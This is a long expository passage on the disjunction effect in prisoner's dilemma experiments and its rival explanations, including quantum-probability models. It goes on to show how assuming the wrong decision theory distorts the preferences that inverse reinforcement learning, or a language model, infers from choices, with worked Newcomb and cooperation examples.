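The researchers conclude that generosity contributes substantially to the disjunction effect, and it does seem to explain some of the harshness toward known defectors. But a disjunction effect also requires people to cooperate more with an unknown player than with a known cooperator, and on average only the deliberation component differed between those two versions.

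### How large the effect is

Later experiments found the same ordering, often with much smaller differences. They include those in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999), *Examining whether there is a disjunction effect in prisoner's dilemma games* (Li and Taplin, 2002), and *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2010). The table gives the percentage who cooperated. The last column shows how far the cooperation rate when the other player's choice was unknown exceeded the higher of the two rates when it was known.

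| Study | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 | 21 |
| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 | 2 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 | 6 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 12 | 11 | 27 | 15 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 20 | 30 | 36 | 6 |

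Busemeyer and colleagues ran their experiment because they found the results of Croson and of Li and Taplin unconvincing. Their 88 students each saw six payoff tables three times and knew they were playing against computer agents. The effect was large and statistically clear, but the design may have inflated it because the uninformed version of each table always came first. If people cooperate less as they gain experience, which is common in repeated dilemmas, part of the 18-point excess comes from this order.

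The 2026 experiment randomized the order and found an excess of 6 points, which was also statistically clear. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded 19 of their 91 recruits, some of them for answering too consistently. People who always make the same choice cannot show a disjunction effect. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than the 21 points found in the original experiment.

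Croson's result needs a different comparison because she asked participants what they believed the other player would do, instead of telling them. The first two figures in her row presumably describe people who expected defection and people who expected cooperation. If the two groups were equally large, about 50% of those who stated a belief cooperated, compared with 70% in the uninformed version. Asking people for a prediction would then have lowered cooperation by about 20 percentage points.

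Evidential reasoning does not explain such a drop. A player who has guessed her partner's move still doesn't know it, so her own choice is as much evidence about it as it was before she guessed. Croson also found the effect in a game that was not a dilemma. Her results suggest that some people cooperate because they have not thought about what the other player will do.

### Failing to think through the cases

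That is close to Shafir and Tversky's own explanation. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, they blame the same failure to think through each possibility that they saw in Newcomb's problem. Hristova and Grinberg explain that knowing the other player's move gives a player a clear reason to defect. Defecting earns the highest payoff if the other player has cooperated, and it avoids the lowest payoff and punishes the other player if they have defected. A player who does not know the move has neither reason in mind.

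Tversky and Shafir reported their best evidence for this in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). Participants imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play it again. Most would play again after a win (69%) or a loss (59%), but only 36% would when they did not yet know the result.

Here the unknown fact is the outcome of a chance event, so choosing to play again is no evidence about whether the first gamble paid off. An evidential reasoner therefore has to obey the sure-thing principle, just as a causal reasoner does. Someone who would play again after either a win or a loss, but not before learning the result, follows neither theory. Tversky and Shafir also found that people obeyed the principle once they were aware of their preference after each outcome.

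The gamble is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems from the original study, the gamble and a decision about a vacation. They reproduced the disjunction effect for the vacation but not reliably for the gamble. Neither problem involves another person, so we can't infer from these results whether the effect in the prisoner's dilemma would replicate.

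If people cooperate because they have not thought the cases through, they should cooperate less when the cases are easier to think through. Hristova and Grinberg tested this with 33 people who played against a computer. Half of the dilemmas had round payoffs, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and half had awkward ones, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. An evidential reasoner should treat the two sets alike, because in both she should cooperate if she thinks her opponent is more than about 58% likely to match her choice.

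When players didn't know their opponent's move, they cooperated 27% of the time with the awkward payoffs and 20% with the round ones. Hristova and Grinberg take this as evidence that complexity causes the effect, since the excess was statistically significant only with the awkward payoffs. But that doesn't show that the results for the two sets differ significantly, and a 7-point difference among 33 people could easily be chance.

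They also tracked participants' eyes. People spent longer looking at the awkward payoffs, which confirms that these were harder to process. When people knew the computer's move, they looked mainly at the two payoffs that were still possible. This fits another of Shafir and Tversky's suggestions, that a player who knows the other's move thinks only about her own best reply, while one who doesn't know it looks at the whole table and notices that both would do better by cooperating.

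### Acting as if a choice had influence

Shafir and Tversky gave another explanation, *quasi-magical thinking*, whose definition Hammond (2008) quotes in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. A person thinks magically if she imagines a six because she believes this will make the die land on six, and quasi-magically if she acts as though she had such an influence but does not really believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, she may feel that a like-minded partner will choose whatever she chooses, so that she is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Once she knows her partner's move, that choice is no longer open for her to feel she can influence.

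Hammond equates quasi-magical thinking with evidential decision theory. The two can produce the same choices, but an evidential reasoner believes in a correlation and can defend acting on it. A quasi-magical thinker need not believe in one, and might be embarrassed if someone pointed out what she was doing.

Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, attribute some cooperation to an *illusion of control*. In its simplest form, this is a false belief that one's choice affects the other player's, and someone who holds it can be an ordinary causal reasoner. All four explanations predict that people will cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice and defect when they do, so telling the explanations apart requires other evidence.

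| Reason for cooperating | If the partner has already moved in secret | If she first works out what she would do in each case | Does she say she has influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoning | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | No |
| Failure to think through the cases | Still cooperates | Defects | No |
| Illusion of control | Defects | Still cooperates | Yes |
| Quasi-magical thinking | Cooperates less, if the timing is made vivid | Unclear | No |

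Timing made no clear difference in Robinson and colleagues' business problems. Hristova and Grinberg tested it in a second experiment by telling 27 new participants that the computer had fixed all 80 of its moves before the session. When participants didn't know the computer's move, they cooperated 21% of the time with awkward payoffs and 14% with round ones, both 6 percentage points lower than in the first experiment.

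Participants in the first experiment already knew that the computer could not see their choices, so the extra sentence only made their lack of influence more obvious. A drop in cooperation would therefore fit quasi-magical thinking well. But the drop is small, and it comes from comparing two separate groups of about 30 people. An evidential reasoner might also have responded to the sentence, since a program that chose all its moves in advance seems less like someone thinking through the same problem at the same time.

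People also cooperate with machines, which is further evidence against generosity as the main explanation. Busemeyer and colleagues' participants cooperated 34% of the time when they didn't know the machine's move, even though they knew no person would benefit. Cox, Karam and Murphy, in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, compared play with and without a human counterpart and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in cooperation.

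Social projection does not easily explain this either, because most people have less reason to expect a program to choose as they do. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the computer as like-minded anyway. If so, they were probably responding more from habit than from a considered estimate of how similar the program was to them.

The most direct way to identify an illusion of control is to ask people how much influence they think they have. *Understanding cooperation in a single-trial Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports two experiments that measured perceived control, reciprocity and willingness to take risks alongside people's choices, partly to test whether researchers can reliably infer such motives from choices. The motives may also work together. *Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* argues that many people want to cooperate if their partner will,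 and that a sense of control is one reason they expect their partner to cooperate. Croson's participants may have wanted to reciprocate in this way, since 68% of those who expected cooperation cooperated, but few of Shafir and Tversky's participants did.

Hammond also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both theories give the same advice as before but many people might choose differently. The person first takes the $1,000, then decides whether to stake it on the opaque box being full. They keep whatever is in the opaque box either way. Staking the money is equivalent to one-boxing, since every outcome pays the same as in the original. But Hammond expects people to find a bet at odds of a thousand to one quite tempting. He has no data, but if he is right, describing a problem differently can change people's choices without changing any payoff or probability.

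### Quantum-probability models

Some psychologists have responded to the disjunction effect by changing the mathematics of probability. On the ordinary view, a person who doesn't know the other player's move expects either defection or cooperation. Her chance of defecting should then be an average of the defection rates when players know the other defected and when they know the other cooperated, weighted by how likely she is to expect each move. In Shafir and Tversky's data, that average must lie between 84% and 97%, but players who didn't know the other's move defected 63% of the time.

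Quantum models, which borrow their mathematics from physics, add a term for interference between the two expectations. *Brainwave Phase Stability* gives the general formula, which for two expectations is

P(D) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2√(*p*₁*p*₂) · cos θ

Here *p*₁ is the probability of expecting defection multiplied by the defection rate against known defectors, and *p*₂ is the probability of expecting cooperation multiplied by the defection rate against known cooperators. The angle θ determines the size and sign of the interference. If the two expectations are equally likely, Shafir and Tversky's rates give *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 0.485 + 0.42 = 0.905. The interference term must then be −0.275, so θ must be about 108°.

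If researchers choose the angle after seeing the result, the formula can fit any rate near these. *Brainwave Phase Stability* reports that θ was about 107° in every experiment with the repeated gamble, which would make the formula testable. In the prisoner's dilemma, again assuming equal expectations, that angle predicts a defection rate of 64% for Shafir and Tversky's participants, close to the actual 63%. But it predicts 53% for the 2026 experiment, where the actual rate was 64%, so a single angle does not fit both experiments.

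Busemeyer and colleagues built a more detailed model with four free parameters. Two describe the person's state of mind after learning each move, one reflects the advantage of defecting, and one is the time spent thinking. The model produced defection rates of 88%, 81% and 69%, compared with 91%, 84% and 66% in their own experiment. With other parameter values, it matched the three rates for the gamble exactly. Fitting three numbers with four parameters is a weak test, and Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data for a rigorous one.

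The model produces a disjunction effect only if it links two states, one in which both players defect and one in which both cooperate. This link ties a person's belief about the other player to her own intended action. Busemeyer and colleagues compare this to quasi-magical thinking, so their model looks more like a mathematical version of that explanation than a rival to it.

In *A quantum probability explanation for violations of "rational" decision theory*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2009) applied a quantum model to the gamble and the prisoner's dilemma, and argued that classical theory had failed to explain either. Nasu and Maruyama have since proved that ordinary probability can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100%. They allow people to be unsure of the other player's move, whereas the older classical model assumed that everyone who doesn't know the move is still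 certain what it is.

For example, suppose 10% of participants feel certain the other player will defect, 10% feel certain the other player will cooperate, and 80% are unsure. If the certain participants behave as they would when told the other player's move, and 56% of the unsure participants defect, the overall defection rate is 63%. This adds two free parameters to the older model, the size of the unsure group and its defection rate. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) likewise shows how to build a simple classical model for any data with a disjunction effect.

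So the effect is not evidence that minds follow quantum probability. But Nasu and Maruyama's model doesn't explain why people who are unsure defect less. The psychological explanations are more informative about this and have fewer parameters. Evidential reasoning needs one number for each person, the projection gap. An illusion of control also needs one, the influence that the person thinks she has. A failure to think through the cases needs two, the share of people who fail and how often those people cooperate. If they guess, they cooperate 50% of the time, and about two-thirds of Shafir and Tversky's participants must have been guessing when they did not know the other player's move.

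Busemeyer and colleagues point out that guessing cannot fully explain these results, because it can only move choice rates toward 50%. When people did not know the result of the first gamble, only 36% accepted the second. Croson's participants cooperated 70% of the time in the uninformed version, which is also hard to explain by guessing.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

A person can also cooperate without even half-believing that her choice is connected to anyone else's. She may ask what would happen if everyone did the same, and refuse to do what she would not want everyone to do. In 2020, the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed that people make some moral judgments this way. In one of their stories, a new fishing hook does no harm if one person uses it but would empty the lake if many did. Participants judged using the hook less acceptable when more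 people wanted to use it. These judgments were about what is permissible, though, and people do not always act on them.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull have put a similar idea into a formula. Let π(*x*, *y*) be a player's own payoff when she chooses *x* and her partner chooses *y*. A person with what they call Kantian preferences, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, values her choice at

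U(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*)

The first term is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if her partner did the same as she does, and κ is the weight she puts on it, from 0 to 1. If cooperating costs her K and gives her partner G, she cooperates when κG is greater than K. The same condition applies to an evidential reasoner, with the projection gap δ replacing κ, and to a generous causal reasoner, with the altruism weight α replacing it. With Busemeyer and colleagues' payoffs, each reasoner cooperates only if her κ, δ or α is more than a third.

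Telling people the other player's move distinguishes the evidential reasoner from the other two. With a known cooperator, a person with Kantian preferences values cooperating at 20 and defecting at 25 − 15κ. With a known defector, she values cooperating at 5 + 15κ and defecting at 10. She therefore cooperates in both cases if κ is more than a third, just as she does when she doesn't know the move, so these preferences do not produce a disjunction effect. Only 3% of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated with a known defector, which suggests that Kantian preferences of that strength were rare among them.

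People may apply the rule less strictly than the formula requires. Someone might ask "what if we both did this?" only while the other player's move is unknown. That would produce the disjunction effect without any belief in correlation or influence, and researchers could not distinguish it from evidential reasoning using the three cooperation rates.

The game in which two players try to pick the same side would distinguish Kantian preferences from generosity. Suppose matching on left pays each player $10 and matching on right pays each $2. A generous player who knows that her partner has picked right will also pick right, since this is better for both. A player with Kantian preferences in the same position compares 10κ for left with 2 for right. If κ is more than 0.2, she picks left, and they both get nothing.

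A sensible rule need not require everyone to cooperate. Hammond points out that it is rarely best for every citizen to vote, because beyond some level of turnout the benefit of an extra vote no longer justifies the burden of casting it. The best rule for everyone to follow may be to vote with a certain probability. Someone who follows such a rule might stay home and still care as much about the result as someone who votes.

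Hammond also considers a large population in which only some people think quasi-magically and the rest always defect. The quasi-magical thinkers can expect at most their own share of the population, ρ, to cooperate. In the simplest case, where each cooperator pays K and full cooperation would give everyone G, cooperating can look worthwhile to them only if ρG is greater than K. If it costs $1 to give $3, more than a third of the population must think this way. A quasi-magical thinker or an evidential reasoner who learns that the share is smaller should defect, while a person with Kantian preferences would keep cooperating.

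## How preferences are inferred from choices, and what a wrong model of the chooser does

The same choice can come from evidential reasoning, a belief in one's own influence, a rule about what everyone should do, or confusion. Calculating a person's goals from a choice therefore requires an assumption about which of these produced it. Computer scientists usually call this method of goal inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores what happens, and works out how to behave. In the inverse problem, it works out the reward function from someone's behavior.

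Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish between inferring a reward function to imitate an expert and inferring one to find out what people want. Imitation can work even if the reward function misrepresents what the expert wants, but finding out what people want requires the right one.

The calculation starts with a list of candidate preferences, θ, each with a prior probability. A human model then gives P(*a* | θ), the probability that someone with preferences θ would choose the act *a*. Once the observer has seen the choice, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each candidate:

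P(θ | *a*) = P(*a* | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(*a* | θ′) · P(θ′)

Candidates gain probability if they made the observed act likely, and lose it if they made the act unlikely. The most common human models assume that people choose well but make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in physics, expresses this as

P(*a* | θ) = exp(β · U<sub>θ</sub>(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · U<sub>θ</sub>(*a*′))

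Here U<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) is the expected utility of act *a* for someone with preferences θ, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher expected utility. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost never pick a worse option.

### Where the decision theory enters

The Boltzmann formula leaves open which expected utility to use. With the causal one, it describes a noisy causal reasoner, and with the evidential one, a noisy evidential reasoner. Most systems never state this choice. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the usual formula for the value of an act when decisions follow one another:

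Q(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

The value Q of doing *a* in situation *s* is the immediate reward r, plus the value of the best act in each possible next situation *s*′, weighted by the probability T of that situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less.

The model's assumption about decision theory is in T, the probability of each result given the situation *s* and the person's act. T looks like an ordinary conditional probability, but it is normally a causal one, because programmers fill it in from the rules of the environment, which determine what follows an act regardless of why the person chose it. The distinction doesn't matter when someone is finding their way across a grid, because *s* already includes everything that affects both the move and its result. It matters in Newcomb's problem, where the person's predisposition affects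 both the choice and the contents of the box, but *s* leaves it out. A standard human model therefore treats everyone as a causal reasoner by default.

Suppose someone plays Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $3, believes the predictor is 90% accurate, and leaves the sure dollar. The observer thinks there is a 90% chance that this person values each dollar at 1 unit, an 8% chance that they are indifferent to money, and a 2% chance that they dislike it and value each dollar at −1. Let β be 3.

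By the causal calculation, one-boxing is worth $1 less than two-boxing, so someone who likes money will one-box with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. Someone indifferent to money will one-box half the time, and someone who dislikes it 95.3% of the time. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is worth 0.8 × $3 − $1 = $1.40 more, so someone who likes money will one-box 98.5% of the time. The table shows what the observer concludes after a person one-boxes once, and after they one-box in three separate problems with unrelated predictors.

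| | Likes money | Indifferent | Dislikes money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Causal model, one choice | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| Causal model, three choices | under 1% | 37% | 63% |
| Evidential model, one choice | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| Evidential model, three choices | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

If the person is an evidential reasoner who likes money, an observer who models them as a causal reasoner grows more confident in the wrong answer about what the person wants with each choice observed.

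An observer who found this conclusion absurd could keep the causal model and attribute the choice to something else, for example noise. If β is only 0.5, someone who likes money one-boxes 38% of the time, so the choice is no longer surprising. But noise can never push that figure above 50%, and in one of the game-show experiments described earlier, 84 of 99 people turned down the sure $1,000.

The observer could also decide that the person has misunderstood the rules and thinks the choice changes what is in the box. This assumption produces the same probabilities as the evidential model, so the observer correctly infers that the person likes money but is wrong about what they believe. An assistant using this model would explain the rules to someone who already understood them, and might then take both boxes on their behalf.

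Finally, the person might enjoy leaving the dollar behind more than having it, and the choice alone doesn't rule this out.

The Boltzmann model also changes the interpretation of Naito and Shirado's results. If noise explains why 15.3% of participants one-boxed with the random generator in Study 2, β was about 1.7. With that β, a causal model predicts 15.3% one-boxing with the AI too. An evidential model predicts 38%, because at the accuracy participants expected, one-boxing's expected payoff was only 28 cents lower than two-boxing's. The actual figures were 42% and 45%. The evidential reading therefore fits better than the average belief alone would suggest, although someone certain that the choice influenced the box would behave the same way.

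### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this ambiguity is. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's preferences into behavior, including the person's biases. For any behavior and any preferences, some planner would produce that behavior from those preferences, because a planner can ignore the preferences and produce the behavior regardless.

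Their observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. They take a related theorem from earlier work, which shows that whatever such an observer does on the person's behalf, it cannot rule out that the person has preferences under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the act with the highest immediate reward. Both programs are barely longer than a description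 of the behavior. An explanation that people would find reasonable, with real goals and recognizable biases, needs a longer program. Another program of about the same length describes a person who has exactly the opposite goals and pursues them so badly that the behavior is the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe parts of this argument as semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one. Their conclusion is that an observer needs assumptions about preferences or planners that it cannot get from behavior. In terms of probability, the human model has to average over planners *p*:

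P(*a* | θ) = Σ P(*a* | θ, *p*) · P(*p*)

This requires the observer to decide how likely each planner is. In the example with the sure dollar, suppose the observer thinks 30% of people reason evidentially and the rest causally. After one choice, the observer puts the chance that the person likes money at 85%, compared with 42% if it considers only causal reasoners, so even a rough allowance for evidential reasoning removes most of the error.

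The theorem assumes that the chooser could be any conceivable planner, including one that tries to fail. An observer who considers only causal and evidential reasoners with ordinary attitudes to money has far fewer explanations to choose from, and the theorem does not show that these are impossible to tell apart.

### Which mistakes are harmless

An observer's model of a person will be wrong in some ways. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in a Boltzmann model are harmless when data are unlimited. A wrong β is harmless because the observer will still correctly rank all the ways the person could behave from best to worst.

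If the observer needs to know only which behavior is best, more mistakes are harmless. The observer can still identify the best act as long as the person takes every available act at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. This doesn't hold if the observer's model assumes that people never make mistakes.

In Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $3 and a predictor that is 90% accurate, an evidential reasoner most often chooses the act that the causal model ranks lower. An observer that assumes the causal model can therefore infer the wrong preferences. This assumption does no harm where the two theories agree, so the errors come from Newcomb-like dilemmas, but the observer will use the mistaken preferences in every other decision it makes for the person.

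The 2023 paper also found that an observer needs the exact discount factor and the exact transition probabilities, the T in the earlier formula. Skalse and Abate presumed that slightly wrong values would give slightly wrong preferences, but left this for later work. A year later, they showed that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behavior identically. However small the error in either quantity, the distance can reach 0.5, at which point the two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

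Assuming the wrong decision theory for a chooser amounts to using the wrong transition probabilities. An evidential reasoner who considers one-boxing thinks the box is 90% likely to be full, but an observer who assumes that person reasons causally might put their estimate at 50%.

An invented example shows how even a tiny mistake can do so much damage. Suppose the observer thinks Box B is full half the time, and a person who one-boxes feels a thrill worth 1,000 units if Box B is full and equally strong dismay if it is empty. On the observer's numbers, these feelings cancel out and the person should choose as they would without them, so the observer cannot tell from the choice whether the person has them. But if the person thinks the chance is 51%, the feelings add 20 units to the value of one-boxing, far more than the dollar.

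Few people have preferences like these, and the negative results may disappear if the observer can rule out such preferences in advance. Both papers acknowledge this. The observer must then be sure that it has not also ruled out the person's real preferences.

### The average case

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion by looking at what happens on average. Like many practical systems, their method uses no prior and picks the preferences that make the observed choices most likely. In the worst case, they too found large errors. For any set of observations in which acts vary continuously, a person who differs only slightly from the human model could lead the observer to infer wildly wrong preferences, but only if that person were biased toward precisely the acts the observer happened to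 see.

They then added a condition, *strong log-concavity*, which rules out sudden jumps in how choices respond to preferences. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not turn them toward vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence

The divergence is a standard measure of how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* is larger when choices respond more sharply to preferences. If the bound holds, improving the human model tightens the limit on the error in the inferred preferences.

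Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people crossing a grid or landing a spacecraft in a video game. Some overestimated their control over events, some were too impatient, and some were still learning the task. For a more realistic test, the researchers had ten real people play the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred preferences shrank as the human model got closer to real behavior, and small mistakes in the model never caused large errors.

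Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be far apart on that measure and still rank all behavior identically, or be very close and rank it in opposite orders. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues' experiments are still useful evidence that ordinary biases may do limited damage, but the observer had only one unknown number to find, such as the position of the landing pad.

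The bound gives little assurance when a model assumes the wrong decision theory. In the example with the sure dollar, the divergence between an evidential reasoner and the causal model is about 2.9, where a perfect model would score zero. If only one choice in a hundred is a Newcomb-like dilemma and the model is right about the rest, the average divergence falls to 0.03. That average is low, but the bound also requires log-concavity in every situation, which fails for any preference that makes no difference to some of a person's choices. Concern for strangers, for example, doesn't affect what someone eats for breakfast. An observer learns about it largely from choices about whether to help or cooperate, and those are often the choices where assuming the wrong decision theory leads to wrong inferences.

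### Learning how people choose

Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who blames short-term thinking may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. To avoid guessing the right bias, Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn from data how the chooser plans.

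Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network needed an extra assumption. The researchers first trained one version on 7,000 examples that included the chooser's preferences. Another version started from the assumption that people choose almost optimally, and adjusted from there. The choosers were twelve kinds of simulated agents moving around a grid, including impatient, overconfident and noisy ones. The researchers then had a program act on the inferred preferences and recorded how much of the possible reward it earned.

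| Assumption about the chooser | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67% |
| Boltzmann | 80% |
| Learned from cases with known preferences | 90% |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal | 86% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning a model of the chooser did better than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's imprecision reduced performance more than learning improved it. With an exact calculation in place of the network, the program earned 98% when the chooser was optimal, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact calculation averaged only 72% across all twelve kinds of chooser. It failed badly with several of the noisy ones.

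Assuming that people are nearly optimal would not help with evidential reasoners. The network learns what "optimal" means from simulated agents that reason causally, and a person who reliably one-boxes chooses very differently from them. Cases with known preferences are more promising, since a network could learn from them that people who want money often take one box and leave the dollar in the other. But preferences can be hard to know even in Newcomb experiments with real money, where some participants cared more about outwitting the AI than about the money.

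None of these studies directly tested what happens when a model assumes the wrong decision theory. Hong and colleagues and Shah and colleagues varied people's patience, skill and beliefs about how the world works, but every simulated chooser reasoned causally. Skalse and Abate do not discuss evidential reasoners, though their theorems are general enough to cover them. The figures given here for Newcomb's problem are therefore calculations, not experimental findings.

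### When a language model does the inferring

A language model can infer goals without an explicit formula, as when a user describes what someone did and asks what that person wants. Its model of how people choose then comes from its training, and may lean toward one decision theory.

The main test of such leanings is DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like dilemmas. According to the research organization Epoch AI, 407 of them have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask for attitudes, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly, when guessing would score 40%. Strong models can therefore reason accurately about these dilemmas,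 but this score doesn't show which kind of reasoning they assume a person is using when nobody tells them.

Language models' own answers lean away from causal decision theory. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, cites a 2024 study that found more one-boxing among more capable models. Its author asked seven current models for their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven one-boxed. When the author cut the larger prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing.

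An evidential reasoner should switch to two-boxing at that prize unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, valued one-boxing at about $991 and two-boxing at $1,010, and switched. Grok calculated the same values but still one-boxed, so its answer did not follow from evidential expected utility. The post is an informal check with only a few prompts per model.

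Models that prefer one box may favor functional decision theory over evidential decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 trials. DTBench scores attitudes only by whether they agree with evidential or causal decision theory, so it does not separately measure a preference for functional decision theory.

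The note's main finding is that training can change a model's leaning. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which a player could give up one point so that the copy gained two. They sampled 16 answers to each dilemma and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores −0.07 and each defector scores 1.07. Training reinforced the answers that scored above average, so it always favored defection.

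Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked an abstract question about it. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to make this effect easy to see, and they do not know how strong it would be in ordinary training. Developers have started to monitor such leanings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

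The decision theory a model endorses is only indirect evidence of how it interprets other people. A person who two-boxes can still understand why someone else one-boxes, and a model that reasons well about both theories may too. A more direct test would be to describe someone who leaves a sure dollar behind and ask the model how likely that person is to like money. With the prior probabilities and β used earlier, an answer near 42% would suggest a causal model of humans, and an answer near 96% would suggest an evidential one.

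People disagree about Newcomb's problem, so a model that always gives the same answer would infer their preferences poorly if it assumed that everyone reasons as it does. A model that leaned toward one-boxing would make the opposite mistake from the causal observer by attributing a considered view about the predictor to all one-boxers, including those who had only misread the rules.

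## How the wrong decision theory misreads cooperation

In Newcomb's problem, an observer with the wrong model of how people decide misjudges how much a person wants money. When the choice involves someone else, the same observer misjudges how much the person cares about others. In an invented game that shows how large this error can be, two strangers each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pay $1 to give the other $3. Each gains $2 if both pay and nothing if neither does.

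Suppose one player cares only about her own winnings, reasons evidentially, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player will choose as she does. Paying is worth 0.8 × $3 − $1 = $1.40 to her, and keeping her dollar is worth 0.2 × $3 = $0.60. She therefore pays, because she expects to end up 80 cents better off than if she kept her dollar.

An observer who assumes she reasons causally treats the other player's choice as fixed, so paying costs her $1 whatever the other player does. The observer infers that she must get something else in return. If the only unknown is her altruism weight α (how much she values a dollar for the other player relative to one for herself), paying is worth 3α − 1 more to her than not paying, or 0.80 when α is 0.6. The observer concludes that she values a stranger's dollar at 60 cents, but she doesn't value it at all.

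A single choice would show only that α is above a third. The observer gets to 0.6 by watching her at different prices. She will pay up to $1.80 to give $3, and so would a causal reasoner with an altruism weight of 0.6. In general, paying K to give the other player G is worth δG − K to a selfish evidential reasoner and αG − K to a causal altruist, so the altruism weight that the observer infers is her projection gap:

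α = δ = P(partner cooperates | she cooperates) − P(partner cooperates | she defects)

K and G have dropped out, so the observer won't discover the mistake by changing the stakes.

Daley and Sadowski (2017) built a theory of games around such players in *Magical thinking*. Each player assigns some probability, called the projection gap, to the other matching her choice, whatever it is, and assumes that the other otherwise chooses independently. Daley and Sadowski regard this belief as a mistake about one's influence, but point out that evidential reasoning leads to the same choices in the games they study. An observer who overlooks an illusion of influence therefore makes the same error as one who overlooks evidential reasoning.

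The observer might instead suppose that she enjoys cooperating. A pleasure worth $1.80 would explain her choice in the original game. But if it cost $2 to give $6, that pleasure would no longer cover the cost, even though her evidential reason to pay would double to $1.60. The pleasure would have to grow with the stakes to explain her choices in both games, which Daley and Sadowski find odd for a warm feeling.

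Many people presumably have some concern for others and also some belief that others will choose as they do. For someone who reasons evidentially and has a true altruism weight of α, paying is worth

δG − K + α(G − δK)

more than not paying. The last part is there because her partner gains G but also becomes more likely, in her eyes, to pay K. An observer who assumes causal reasoning will infer the weight

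A = (α + δ) / (1 + αδ)

With a true weight of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3, A is 0.47, so the observer more than doubles her generosity.

### Where the two readings separate

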